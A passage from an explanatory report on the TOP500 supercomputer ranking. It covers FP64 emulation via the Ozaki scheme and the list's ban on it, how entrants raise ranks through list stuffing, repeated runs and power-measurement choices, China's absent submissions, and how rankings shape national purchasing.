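2. Split each number into its hundreds and the rest: 314 into 3 and 14, 27 into 0 and 27, 125 into 1 and 25, and 608 into 6 and 8.
3. Work out the sum for every combination of parts:
   - hundreds × hundreds: 3 × 1 + 0 × 6 = 3
   - hundreds × rest: 3 × 25 + 0 × 8 = 75
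   - rest × hundreds: 14 × 1 + 27 × 6 = 176
   - rest × rest: 14 × 25 + 27 × 8 = 566
4. Put the results together: 3 × 10,000 + (75 + 176) × 100 + 566 = 55,666. Dividing by 10,000 gives 5.5666.

Multiplying two matrices takes one low-precision matrix multiplication for each pair of parts. Splitting each number into two parts requires four multiplications, and splitting it into seven requires up to 49, although a program can skip those that affect only the last digits.

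Ozaki-II needs fewer, because it uses remainders instead of parts. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) set out the steps in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. For the same sum, choose the divisors 99, 100 and 101, no two of which have a common factor, and replace every number by its remainder:

| Divisor | Sum with remainders | Remainder of the result |
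|---|---|---|
| 99 | 17 × 26 + 27 × 14 = 820 | 28 |
| 100 | 14 × 25 + 27 × 8 = 566 | 66 |
| 101 | 11 × 24 + 27 × 2 = 318 | 15 |

By the Chinese remainder theorem, 55,666 is the only whole number from 0 to 999,899 that leaves these three remainders. This method took three multiplications instead of four. For real FP64 numbers, Uchino and colleagues calculate that INT8 hardware, which multiplies 8-bit integers, needs at least 14 divisors and therefore at least 14 multiplications.

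Only the scaling in the first step can lose digits, because everything after it is exact. Each row is scaled by a single factor, so small numbers can lose digits when they share a row with much larger ones. If the hardware had room for three digits and a row contained 300 and 0.0314, the smaller number would round to zero, which would matter a lot if the other matrix multiplied it by something large. Emulation software can use more digits for such rows or fall back on native FP64 (64-bit operations that the chip performs directly). HPL's matrix is a fairly easy case because its entries are random and similar in size.

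### Why emulation became attractive

Fourteen multiplications in place of one sounds like a bad bargain, but AI chips do low-precision arithmetic so much faster that it often pays. Uchino and colleagues list these peak speeds for three NVIDIA GPUs, in trillions of operations per second:

| GPU | Native FP64 | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 150 | 4,500 |
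| Rubin | 33 | 250 | 17,500 |

The B200's INT8 hardware could in theory supply about 320 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 (4,500 / 14), compared with 37 teraflop/s of native FP64. Converting numbers between FP64 and INT8 removes much of this advantage.

*DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2023) showed that an INT8 version of Ozaki-I could outrun native FP64 on consumer GPUs, which have little FP64 hardware. The next year NVIDIA presented a comparison of emulated and native HPL at the ISC conference, according to RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 4th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). Dongarra, one of the TOP500's editors, and colleagues, most of them from NVIDIA, then published preliminary figures for HPL on one B200. Emulation nearly doubled the speed, from 34.5 to 68.4 teraflop/s, and delivered 1.7 times the speed per watt.

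NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list 33 teraflop/s of native FP64 and about 200 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026). *ISC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) had predicted a huge FP64 figure for Rubin, with a tiny footnote disclosing the emulation. NVIDIA was more open than that and listed the emulated speed separately.

In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) reported matrix multiplication speeds of up to 175 teraflop/s, 5.5 times the native speed. A quantum chemistry program ran only twice as fast overall, since the rest of its work did not speed up. If nothing else changed, matrix multiplication must have taken about 60 percent of the program's original running time.

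NVIDIA's rival AMD disagrees with this approach. Kampman (2026), in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*, reports AMD's claims that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10 percent of high-performance computing workloads and triple memory use. The extra memory is a serious problem because many scientific programs already run short of it, as Lockwood notes in *Ozaki scheme*. AMD also has a product to sell, the MI430X, which offers up to 200 teraflop/s of native FP64 according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*. The two companies therefore advertise almost the same number for quite different abilities.

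Independent tests of emulation would help. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to find out when emulation is safe, when its overhead is too high, and how its speed depends on the range of numbers in the matrices.

### What the rule on emulation covers

The TOP500's rule now excludes "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". Older wordings named only Strassen's method and refinement. The project gives no date for the addition, but the editors probably made it between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Lockwood heard no meaningful discussion of the Ozaki scheme's role at the TOP500 session in June 2025, and wrote that November that HPL runs could not use it. The clause appears in the 2026 call for participation. The date remains uncertain, partly because the general requirement for FP64 operations could have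 justified a ban before the clause existed.

The word "integer" is awkward because chipmakers are moving to low-precision floating-point hardware. Uchino and colleagues designed their new version of Ozaki-II for FP8. It splits each remainder into two small numbers and needs at least 12 divisors with three multiplications each, or 36 in all. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Hoefler, 2026) extends the approach to FP6, improves the FP8 and FP4 versions, and reports speeds of up to 83 times native FP64 on the B300. INT8 hardware on that chip could reach at most about nine times native FP64, so the rest of the gain must have come from floating-point formats. Read literally, the clause does not exclude the methods that would raise a B300's score the most.

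That reading is probably wrong. The clause only gives an example of what the general requirement excludes, and a run that replaces FP64 multiplications with FP8 ones does not perform ⅔n³ double-precision operations. The FP8 method is also effectively integer arithmetic, because it uses FP8 only to store and multiply whole numbers, and FP8 can represent every whole number from −16 to 16 exactly.

The rules could still be worded better. NVIDIA says its emulation runs on "integer Tensor Cores" (circuits for matrix multiplication), but Rubin's INT8 speed is far too low to produce 175 teraflop/s. The company also mentions a new number format, TI16, that speeds up the calculation. An entrant should not have to work out what kind of circuit the emulation uses to know whether a run is legal. The editors could avoid this by requiring native FP64 instructions for the factorization.

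Enforcing the ban looks easier than defining it. NVIDIA's mathematics library can apply emulation without any change to the program that calls it, so an entrant could break the rule without touching HPL's code and still pass the accuracy check. But TOP500 could often detect emulation from the score, since 68.4 teraflop/s is well above the B200's native maximum of about 40. TOP500 can also remove a system from the list without giving a reason.

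### Whether equal accuracy should count equally

Lockwood thinks the ban makes little sense, because the Ozaki scheme can produce an equally accurate answer much faster than FP64 hardware. A person who needs to solve a large dense system cares about the answer, the time and the electricity bill, not how the chip multiplies. Emulation is also not new. Dongarra and colleagues point out that computers typically did all their floating-point arithmetic in software until the mid-1950s. The ban will also produce odd rankings as chips devote less hardware to FP64. A machine built from B300s would score about a thirtieth as much as one with the same number of B200s, although the two chips are much closer in speed with emulation.

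The best argument for the ban is that the Ozaki scheme would raise HPL scores much more than it would speed up most scientific programs. The scheme accelerates only matrix multiplication, while an FP64 unit can speed up many kinds of calculation. HPL solves a large dense system, so it would get nearly the full benefit.

But the present rule already lets HPL use faster hardware that some programs can't. The H200 has a peak of 67 teraflop/s in FP64 on its Tensor Cores and 33.5 on its general-purpose units. HPL can use the Tensor Cores, while a program with no matrix multiplication is limited to the general-purpose units. Allowing emulation would widen the same gap from a factor of two on the H200 to about six on Rubin.

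Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science and joined the TOP500's steering committee in 2026, argues that emulation can do much more. In his model, FP8 hardware could handle most of the matrix-based calculations in science at close to FP64 accuracy, including many whose speed is limited by memory. This would require software that keeps intermediate results on the chip and converts numbers very efficiently. But three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many physics programs use, would take roughly five to seven times as long as memory speed alone would require, and some sparse-matrix calculations would have to stay on native FP64 units for now. Matsuoka leaves the full measurements to a later paper, so his argument is not yet a good reason to change the rule.

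Lockwood expects that if the TOP500 allowed emulation, the top machines would jump past the range from one to ten exaflop/s to tens of exaflop/s. This would look like a sudden advance in hardware and spoil comparisons with earlier lists. Publishing emulated HPL as a separate score would avoid the problem, but HPL-MxP's record is not encouraging. In June 2025 its awards all went to machines also near the top of the main list, and Lockwood found that nobody was submitting a score for HPL-MxP alone.

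## How entrants raise their rank or stay off the list

Owners who follow the rules for solving the equations can still choose what to enter as one machine, how many times to run the test and whether to submit the result. Most of these choices break no rule, but some have greatly changed the TOP500's figures.

### Many similar clusters

Suppose that in 2019 an internet company owned enough identical servers to reach 12 petaflop/s on Linpack. A place on the list then required a little over one petaflop/s, so the company could have run the test once and taken one place, or divided the servers into ten clusters and taken ten. The total speed would have been the same, but with ten clusters the manufacturer could have advertised ten of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers instead of one, and the host country's total would have risen by ten.

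ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019) found that the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo had supplied 47 of the 94 new systems on that list. Of these, 31 had the same Intel processor, which dated from 2016, and the same 40-gigabit Ethernet network. ServeTheHome concluded from this hardware that they were web-hosting clusters, and called the practice of submitting them "list stuffing". The inference is reasonable, since buyers of new scientific machines rarely choose three-year-old processors.

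According to VentureBeat's *TOP500: China has 219 of the world's fastest supercomputers* (2019), China first overtook the United States in number of systems in 2017, by 202 to 143. By June 2019 the count was 219 to 116, and three manufacturers, Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon, had supplied 208 of the Chinese systems. Worldwide, the three had 307 of the 500 places (Lenovo 173, Inspur 71 and Sugon 63), according to China Daily's *China dominates list of Top 500 supercomputers* (2019). In November 2019 China had 228 systems and the United States had 117, as Sun (2019) reported in *China ranks 1st in number of supercomputers*.

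Other countries gained entries on the list too, because 99 of Lenovo's 173 systems were outside China. TOP500 (2019) counted 14 systems in Ireland that November and 11 in the United Kingdom, probably because internet companies put data centres in Ireland.

Splitting a cluster into several entries leaves a country's total speed unchanged, so total speed is a better measure for comparing countries than the number of systems. In November 2019, according to TOP500, China had 45.6 percent of the systems but 32.3 percent of the combined speed, while the United States had 23.4 percent of the systems and 37.1 percent of the speed. The average Chinese system therefore ran at about 2.3 petaflop/s and the average American one at about 5.2.

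These entries apparently broke no written rule. A system has to be able to solve a range of scientific problems, and a web-hosting cluster can do that, if slowly. One of ServeTheHome's readers also objected that the computing power exists whether or not a laboratory uses it. That would be a fair point if the TOP500 were only a list of installed hardware, but its stated aim is to rank systems "in common use for high end applications". Outsiders often cannot tell whether a particular cluster fits that aim. For example, the TOP500's page for one owner in China, *Internet Service J*, gives no real name, city or web address.

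### Partial and repeated runs

The TOP500 ranks each machine by its best result, and owners can submit a better one before each new list. They can therefore enter an unfinished machine and improve its score later. Aurora's first entry, in November 2023, used 59 percent as many nodes as its run six months later. Such an entry misleads nobody, because it understates the finished machine's speed. The owner gains an earlier place on a list that comes out only twice a year.

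JUPITER did the same in 2025. It reached 793.4 petaflop/s in June and one exaflop/s in November, according to a DatacenterDynamics report quoted in *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025). TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) notes that the system was fully installed by then. JUPITER ranked fourth both times, but the higher score made it Europe's first exascale system. Its November score was 1,000,184 teraflop/s, and it would have fallen short of one exaflop/s if its run of two hours and seven minutes had taken a second and a half longer.

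El Capitan was already in first place when its owners raised its score from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s in November 2025. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11,039,616 cores for the older result and 11,340,000 for the newer one. The score rose 3.8 percent and the number of cores 2.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from using more of the machine.

Repeating a run on the same hardware can also raise the score, because results vary a little and only the best one counts. If they vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 percent above the machine's typical speed. Repeated runs would not have changed first place in 2026, because LineShine led by more than 20 percent. But Aurora was only 1.2 percent ahead of JUPITER, so they could have reversed fourth and fifth place. The TOP500 doesn't publish the number of attempts.

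### Machines joined for a test

A laboratory can combine two machines for a single run. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory temporarily joined its Sequoia and Vulcan systems into a machine of nearly two million cores, known as Sequoia-25, and ran HPL on it for 28 hours. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) uses the run to study power consumption. A laboratory can have good reasons for this kind of test, such as finding out how its software behaves on a larger machine.

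The potential gain in rank is large. HPL loses little speed as a machine grows, so joining two equal machines with a good enough network would nearly double the score. But entering the pair as one permanent system would break the rules. TOP500 expects systems to be "persistent and available for use for an extended period of time" and excludes any that an owner assembles only to run Linpack and gain an entry. Many permanent machines also run Linpack before they have any users, however, so a temporary system can look the same as a permanent one on the day of submission.

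### Choosing when to measure power

The Green500 ranks the systems on the TOP500 by energy efficiency, in gigaflop/s per watt. Until 2015 an entrant could divide the average speed of the whole run by the average power during only part of it. Level 1, the least demanding of the three official ways to measure power, required readings for about a fifth of the run, taken anywhere in its middle 80 percent.

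This had been sensible for older machines, which drew nearly constant power. In a GPU machine, however, power falls towards the end of the run, when the GPUs are no longer fully busy. Scogland and colleagues compared four runs, with average power in kilowatts:

| Machine | Length of run | Whole run | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse (CPUs only) | 7 hours | 398.7 | 398.1 | 398.2 |
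| Sequoia-25 (CPUs only) | 28 hours | 11,503.3 | 11,628.7 | 11,244.2 |
| Piz Daint (with GPUs) | 1.5 hours | 833.4 | 873.8 | 698.4 |
| L-CSC (with GPUs) | 1.5 hours | 59.1 | 63.9 | 46.8 |

Measuring power over only the last fifth of the L-CSC run would have raised its efficiency by 26 percent. The rules excluded the final tenth of a run, so the largest permitted gain would have been 23.9 percent. L-CSC was first on the Green500 at the time, with a lead of under 20 percent over third place.

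The Japanese cluster TSUBAME-KFC benefited from this. For the November 2013 list, choosing the best interval cut its measured power by 10.9 percent, which raised its measured efficiency by about 12 percent. The rules allowed this choice, although it did not reduce the electricity the machine used.

Entrants could also choose which nodes to measure. Level 1 required only a sixty-fourth of the machine. The EE HPC Working Group (2014), which wrote the measurement rules, asked "Which 64th of the machine?" in slides for a conference session that year. Chips of the same model need slightly different voltages, and software can identify the ones with the lowest voltages. Even a random sample could be too small. Scogland and colleagues calculated that the rule required measuring only four nodes of a 210-node machine, which gave a margin of error of 3.2 percent. For a machine with 18,688 nodes, the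 margin was 0.2 percent.

"Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements" recommended measuring power for the whole timed part of the run, on at least 16 nodes or a tenth of the machine, whichever is more. The Energy Efficient HPC Working Group adopted the recommendations on duration and number of nodes, and the TOP500 and Green500 planned to apply them from late 2015. Measuring the whole run prevents entrants from choosing an interval when the machine draws less power, but the rules could improve only measured figures. Of the 267 power figures submitted for the November 2014 Green500, 233 were derived from other numbers, such as manufacturers' specifications.

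Efficiency rankings still depend on what owners enter. TOP500 acknowledges that smaller machines have an advantage over larger ones with the same technology. KAIROS, a French system, ranked first on the Green500 in June 2026 but only 446th on the TOP500. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung's SSC-24 reached 106.2 petaflop/s. The Green500's top ten includes a separate entry called the SSC-24 Energy Module, which reached 3.82 petaflop/s, less than 4% of the main system's speed.

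Nine of the top ten systems have a power figure, and eight of those also have an official efficiency higher than their listed speed divided by their listed power. KAIROS is listed at 3.046 petaflop/s and 46 kilowatts, which gives 66 gigaflop/s per watt, but its official efficiency is 73.3. For Capella in Dresden, the same calculation gives 54, but the official figure is 68.1. The official efficiency probably comes from a separate run with the chips set to use less power. L-CSC improved its efficiency by 22 percent by adjusting voltage and clock speed. Such savings are real, but a reader could easily assume that a machine reaches its listed speed and efficiency at the same time.

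### The TOP500's defences

A manufacturer could fill its own halls with unsold machines to increase its share of the list. To limit this, TOP500 caps the combined speed of the systems at a manufacturer's own sites at 5 percent of the speed of all its installed systems. The five machines from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in the June 2026 top ten add up to about 4,650 petaflop/s, so they alone would entitle the company to some 230 petaflop/s at its own sites. Portage, an HPE machine in the Green500's top ten, uses 24.5 of that. The cap is much stricter for small manufacturers. In November 2026 the slowest machine on the list ran at 2.857 petaflop/s, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), so a company would need about 57 petaflop/s of installed systems to fit even one such machine under the cap. (TOP500 does round in the manufacturer's favour.)

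The cap didn't affect Lenovo's clusters, because they belonged to customers. It is also hard to apply to cloud companies that build machines for themselves. TOP500 lists Microsoft Azure as both the manufacturer and the owner of Eagle, the seventh-fastest machine. Eagle accounts for far more than 5 percent of Microsoft's listed speed, so it would break the cap if Azure counted as a manufacturer's site. The editors evidently don't count it as one.

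The editors also check a random sample of entries by asking whoever supplied the information to put them in contact with the site. This helps them estimate how many entries are wrong, but is unlikely to catch a particular one. TOP500 does not give the size of the sample. If it were 50, a single false entry would have a 90 percent chance of escaping the check, while a batch of 31 systems would have a more than 95 percent chance of having at least one checked. It is also much easier to confirm that a machine exists than that it is in regular use for science.

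The last defence is the editors' discretion. Entrants have to accept that courts can't review the editors' decisions on inclusion and rank. This lets the editors act against tricks the rules don't cover, and without it a term as vague as "general purpose" would be hard to enforce. But the editors can also remove a system without giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell how strictly or consistently they apply the rules.

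### SPEC's ban on benchmark specials

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests for processors and ordinary computers, has a more precise rule against gaming. Its rules for the CPU 2026 tests prohibit "benchmark specials", techniques tuned so narrowly to a SPEC test that they would not reasonably apply to independently written, real programs.

A technique fails if, for instance, it recognises the test by its name or relies on information that could only have come from the test. An entrant can get a technique accepted by showing that it speeds up at least one independent real program by more than 1.75 percent, comparing the median of ten runs with the technique on and off. SPEC must be able to examine the program's source code. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC uses more subjective criteria, such as whether the technique works on clearly different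 kinds of code.

Unlike SPEC, the TOP500 does not require an optimization to help programs other than the benchmark. It restricts the method of calculation but otherwise lets entrants rewrite the solver purely to run HPL faster. The TOP500 bans NVIDIA's emulated FP64, which doubled the speed of a quantum chemistry program and so would probably pass SPEC's test.

SPEC also handles variation between runs differently. Entrants either run each test three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower result. With the same 1 percent standard deviation as before, the slower of two runs is on average about 0.6 percent below the typical speed. Entrants could still repeat the whole procedure, but they would need two good runs in the same attempt to benefit.

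SPEC has no independent auditor either, and its rules rely on the tester's honesty. Its main protection is that other people can repeat the test, because the parts have to be available to ordinary customers and the report has to describe the settings. The TOP500 could ask for fuller reports, including the number of attempts, but it can't copy this protection for its leading machines, because nobody else has a LineShine, for example, to test.

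### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can best check a reported score by comparing machines with the same chips. JUPITER and ROMEO-2025, a much smaller French system, both use NVIDIA's GH200, and both score 208 gigaflop/s per core by TOP500's figures. The even smaller KAIROS reaches 233. If JUPITER's owners had reported 1.3 exaflop/s, the figure would have stood out. Outsiders can't check LineShine this way, because no other machine in the top ten uses its LX2 processor.

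Such comparisons can show that a score is plausible, but not how many runs the owner tried or whether the machine still exists in the same form a year later. An exaggeration of 3 percent would also be harder to detect this way than one of 30 percent.

### China's missing machines

For several years China's fastest computers were not on the list. Sunway OceanLight probably sustained about 1.05 exaflop/s and Tianhe-3 about 1.3, according to estimates in DatacenterDynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers with no exascale systems*. OceanLight was in place in 2021, when Japan's Fugaku led the TOP500 with 0.442 exaflop/s. Tom's Hardware notes that both Chinese machines became known through scientific papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize. Dongarra said in 2022 that the TOP500 had received no results from either machine, according to the South China Morning Post's *No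 sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. China's own list of its 100 fastest machines also left them out, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025).

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting systems. insideHPC says 2017, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* says 2016, and Tom's Hardware says about 2021. The two earlier dates can't be right for China as a whole, because 45 of the 94 new systems on the June 2019 list were Chinese. They are more plausible for the largest machines, since TaihuLight, which entered in 2016, was the last Chinese system to lead the list before LineShine.

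The usual explanation for the end of Chinese submissions is fear of American sanctions. Tom's Hardware reports that the submissions stopped after the US government put Sugon and the centre that runs TaihuLight on its trade blacklist. Dongarra suggested in 2023 that if China took first place, the United States might restrict technology further (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, also gave the risk of sanctions as one reason for the secrecy (South China Morning Post, *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*).

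The engineers seem to have wanted recognition. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not permitted to submit, and The Next Platform heard off the record that some resented the lack of credit for their work. All this is second-hand, and the responsible ministry did not answer the South China Morning Post's questions. Still, sources on both sides give the same reason for staying off the list, and it fits the timing. Poor performance is a less likely reason, since OceanLight would have beaten Fugaku even at half its estimated speed.

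China's reason for submitting LineShine in 2026 is less clear. One possible reason is that LineShine has its own processor design and network, and a country that can build such a machine without American chips has less to fear from losing access to them.

### What missing entries do to national totals

If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had been on the November 2025 list at their estimated speeds, they would have ranked third and fourth, moving JUPITER from fourth to sixth. They would have made up about 14 percent of the list's total speed. TOP500 called JUPITER its first exascale system outside the United States, but unlisted systems outside the country had almost certainly reached exascale earlier.

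The number of Chinese systems has fallen by more than 90 percent since its peak. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives the figure for June 2026, and the other figures come from sources already named:

| List | Systems in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 228 | Sun |
| 2023 | 134 | DatacenterDynamics |
| November 2025 | 40 | *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* |
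| June 2026 | 30 | Institute of Physics Belgrade |
| November 2026 | 18 | Xinhua |

The number of Chinese computers on the list fell by nine tenths because old machines dropped off as the minimum speed rose, and few new Chinese ones replaced them. The peak and the low are both misleading, because the peak included many commercial clusters and the low leaves out an unknown number of large machines. In November 2026, TOP500 still noted that no big Chinese system other than LineShine had been reported.

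A single submission can have a large effect in the other direction. The combined speed of the list rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine alone accounted for nearly three fifths of the increase. China now has 3.6 percent of the listed systems, but LineShine provides 11 percent of the total speed. If its owners had not submitted it, China would look like a minor power in supercomputing on the list, even though it would have the same machines.

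The American total is also too low. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among the centres that do not submit results. That centre also kept its Blue Waters machine off the list. Many commercial AI clusters are also missing.

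## Effects on purchasing and national competition

Governments own most of the machines at the top of the TOP500, so a rank can influence public spending. In principle, a press release announces the rank, politicians adopt a speed as a national target, and a legislature pays for a machine to reach it. The buyer then writes the speed into the specification, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate it in an acceptance test before getting paid. There is clear evidence of the early steps, but much less that the list has changed what laboratories buy.

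The press stage is the easiest to confirm. Readers of news reports on LineShine learn its rank correctly but not much else. *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls the TOP500 a list "sometimes viewed as a measure of a nation's technological prowess". Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* says LineShine has over 13 million CPUs, but that is the number of cores, not processors.

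Some heads of computing centres say the rank also helps to raise money. Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, told a 2018 conference panel that the list was relevant "clearly from a political point of view and a funding point of view". HPCwire's *HPC Under the Covers* (2018) quotes him as saying that it could even be a distraction for anyone with scientific goals. China's TaihuLight was five times as fast as his machine, Piz Daint, in FLOP/s, but Piz Daint did better on a test from the weather and climate community.

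### The Earth Simulator

In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC had built for climate and geophysical research, took first place with 35.9 teraflop/s. The American machine it displaced, ASCI White, had reached 7.2. Jack Dongarra compared the shock to the Soviet launch of Sputnik and called the machine a "Computenik".

The US government set up a task force on high-end computing in 2003. The next year Congress passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which authorised $165 million over three years. That year the department chose Oak Ridge, where Frontier now runs, as the site of a new centre for very large scientific machines.

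The American funding that followed the Earth Simulator's first place is probably the best example of a rank leading to money, but the machine was also extremely fast on real programs. A model of the global atmosphere ran on it at 26.6 teraflop/s, about 65 percent of the theoretical peak, and won a Gordon Bell Prize in 2002. American climate scientists would have had reason to worry even without the list. The new money also came too late to explain how the United States regained first place in November 2004. It did so with IBM's Blue Gene/L, which came out of a partnership with Livermore that dated from 2001.

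William Kramer, then deputy project director of the Blue Waters supercomputer at the University of Illinois, used the Earth Simulator to argue that the list mostly ranks budgets. In *Is There a Life After the Top500?* (2012), he suggested that the Earth Simulator might have cost five to ten times as much as the machine in second place, ASCI White. The usual figures give a smaller ratio, at roughly $350 million to $400 million for the Earth Simulator and $110 million for ASCI White. On those figures, Japan paid less than four times as much for five times the Linpack speed.

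### Tianhe-1A and the exascale target

China first led the list in November 2010, when Tianhe-1A reached 2.57 petaflop/s, ahead of Oak Ridge's Jaguar at 1.76. Much of Tianhe-1A's speed came from American GPUs. Two months later, in his State of the Union address, President Obama cited China's possession of the world's fastest computer as a sign of the competition the United States faced.

In a December 2010 report, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology warned that a single-minded focus on leading in FLOP/s was probably not in the national interest. The council argued that an arms race would be expensive and could take money from the basic research that might produce better kinds of computer. China's Tianhe-1A held first place for only one list before Japan's K computer passed it with 8.2 petaflop/s.

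The US Energy Department's laboratories held planning meetings for exascale computing in 2007, three years before China's Tianhe-1A topped the list, so the American exascale programme did not start as a reply to that machine. The programme's target, 10¹⁸ operations per second, is a round number with no special significance for simulations.

Governments defined the exascale target differently in official documents. Obama's July 2015 executive order on strategic computing called for about 100 times the performance of 10-petaflop/s machines "across a range of applications". That equals about one exaflop/s, but a good Linpack score alone would not satisfy the wording. The European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC, its supercomputing partnership, defines exascale as the ability to perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. JUPITER's November 2025 run reached this threshold without improving its rank,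 so reaching it evidently mattered apart from rank. The Institute of Physics Belgrade described Europe's results on the June 2026 list as a milestone in Europe's strategy for "technological sovereignty".

The specification for Argonne's Aurora supercomputer changed to meet a national speed goal, which politicians easily confuse with a place on the TOP500. Argonne originally ordered a machine of about 180 petaflop/s for 2018. After Intel abandoned the processor planned for it, the Energy Department and Intel replaced the order with one for an exascale machine, due in 2021. Aurora didn't reach one exaflop/s on Linpack until 2024.

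Countries can also respond to a rival's high rank with restrictions. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine then ranked first. The official reason was nuclear weapons research, not the rank. Tianhe-2's builders used Chinese accelerators in place of the Intel processors.

### LineShine as a political event

According to Dongarra (2026), development of LineShine's hardware started in 2023. China therefore decided to build the machine about three years before it decided to submit a score, and may have built it for reasons other than the list. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that China's wish for recognition surprised him, but the machine's rank did not (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

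Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters he thinks China hopes to convince the world that American export controls are useless. LineShine is good evidence that the controls did not prevent China from building a very fast machine for FP64 work with its own processors. It contains no advanced AI chips, so it provides little evidence about them.

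The American response is harder to identify. On 23 July 2026, a month after LineShine took first place, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported a $5 billion step in a government programme to apply AI to science. But the programme was already eight months old. The Energy Department had also announced nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories in October 2025, when El Capitan was still in first place (Zhang, 2025).

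By November 2026 the programme's director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more money, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Directors of large programmes ask for money whoever leads the TOP500. Timing alone is weak evidence that a policy responds to the list. President Trump signed an order meant to put the United States ahead of China in quantum computing the day before LineShine's debut. Had he signed it a day or two later, it would have looked like a response.

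### Buying by application speed

Large laboratories have long had other ways to specify a machine. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), an Energy Department centre in California, uses a measure called Sustained System Performance (SSP). *The NERSC Sustained System Performance (SSP) Metric* (Kramer, Shalf and Strohmaier, 2005) describes the measure and states that Linpack mostly tracks theoretical peak speed. Strohmaier was also one of the TOP500's editors.

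For the purchase described in the paper, NERSC chose seven programs from its users' work in fields including climate, chemistry and fusion. Bidders ran them at the scale scientists would use, or projected the speed if the hardware did not exist yet. The SSP is the geometric mean of the seven speeds, which is the seventh root of their product. Doubling the speed of any one program raises the SSP by about 10 percent, so a manufacturer gains little by tuning only the easiest one.

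NERSC then adds up the SSP over three years from a common starting date and divides by the price. Suppose it has two bids:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak (teraflop/s) | 150 | 100 |
| SSP (teraflop/s) | 10 | 16 |
| Delivery | Start of year 1 | Start of year 2 |
| Total over three years (teraflop/s-years) | 30 | 32 |
| Price | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total per million dollars | 0.60 | 0.64 |

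Machine A would rank higher on a list based on peak speed and arrives a year earlier, but Machine B offers slightly more scientific work for the money.

The SSP also serves as the acceptance test. The manufacturer promises a total over the machine's lifetime, and NERSC keeps measuring the SSP at regular intervals after acceptance. Regular testing revealed that one NERSC system lost about 5 percent of its speed every month until someone restarted it, a decline that a single Linpack run on a new machine would not have shown.

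CORAL, a joint purchase by Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, used a similar method in 2014. Each test program had a figure of merit that measured its rate of useful work in suitable units, such as particles moved per second. Bidders had to project how much higher this rate would be on their proposed machine than on the laboratories' existing ones. The targets were an average fourfold increase on very large jobs and an average sixfold increase on collections of smaller ones.

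The CORAL request also set minimums for peak speed (100 petaflop/s) and memory (4 petabytes), so a bidder could not pay for peak speed by cutting memory below that minimum. Two of the resulting machines, Summit and Sierra, ranked first and second on the TOP500 in November 2018. Buyers who choose a machine for its application performance can therefore still get a high rank, at least with a budget that large.

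These measures require someone to adapt the programs to every candidate machine and to judge which programs to include. Kramer and colleagues also want each new purchase to use a revised set, because manufacturers learn to design for any test that stays the same. Revising the set makes the SSP better for choosing a machine but much worse for comparing machines built decades apart.

### Blue Waters and Kramer's case against the list

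The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for Blue Waters, which had over 22,000 nodes without GPUs, about 3,000 with them, and 1.5 petabytes of memory. Its owners decided early in 2012 not to submit it to the TOP500. That November, Kramer explained why in *Top problems with the TOP500* (2012).

His most serious charge is that centres under pressure to rank highly buy unbalanced machines, giving up memory and storage for faster arithmetic. He wrote that Blue Waters could have had three to four times its peak speed for the same price if it had used only GPU nodes, with very little memory and extremely small storage. Many of its science teams would have found such a machine very hard to program.

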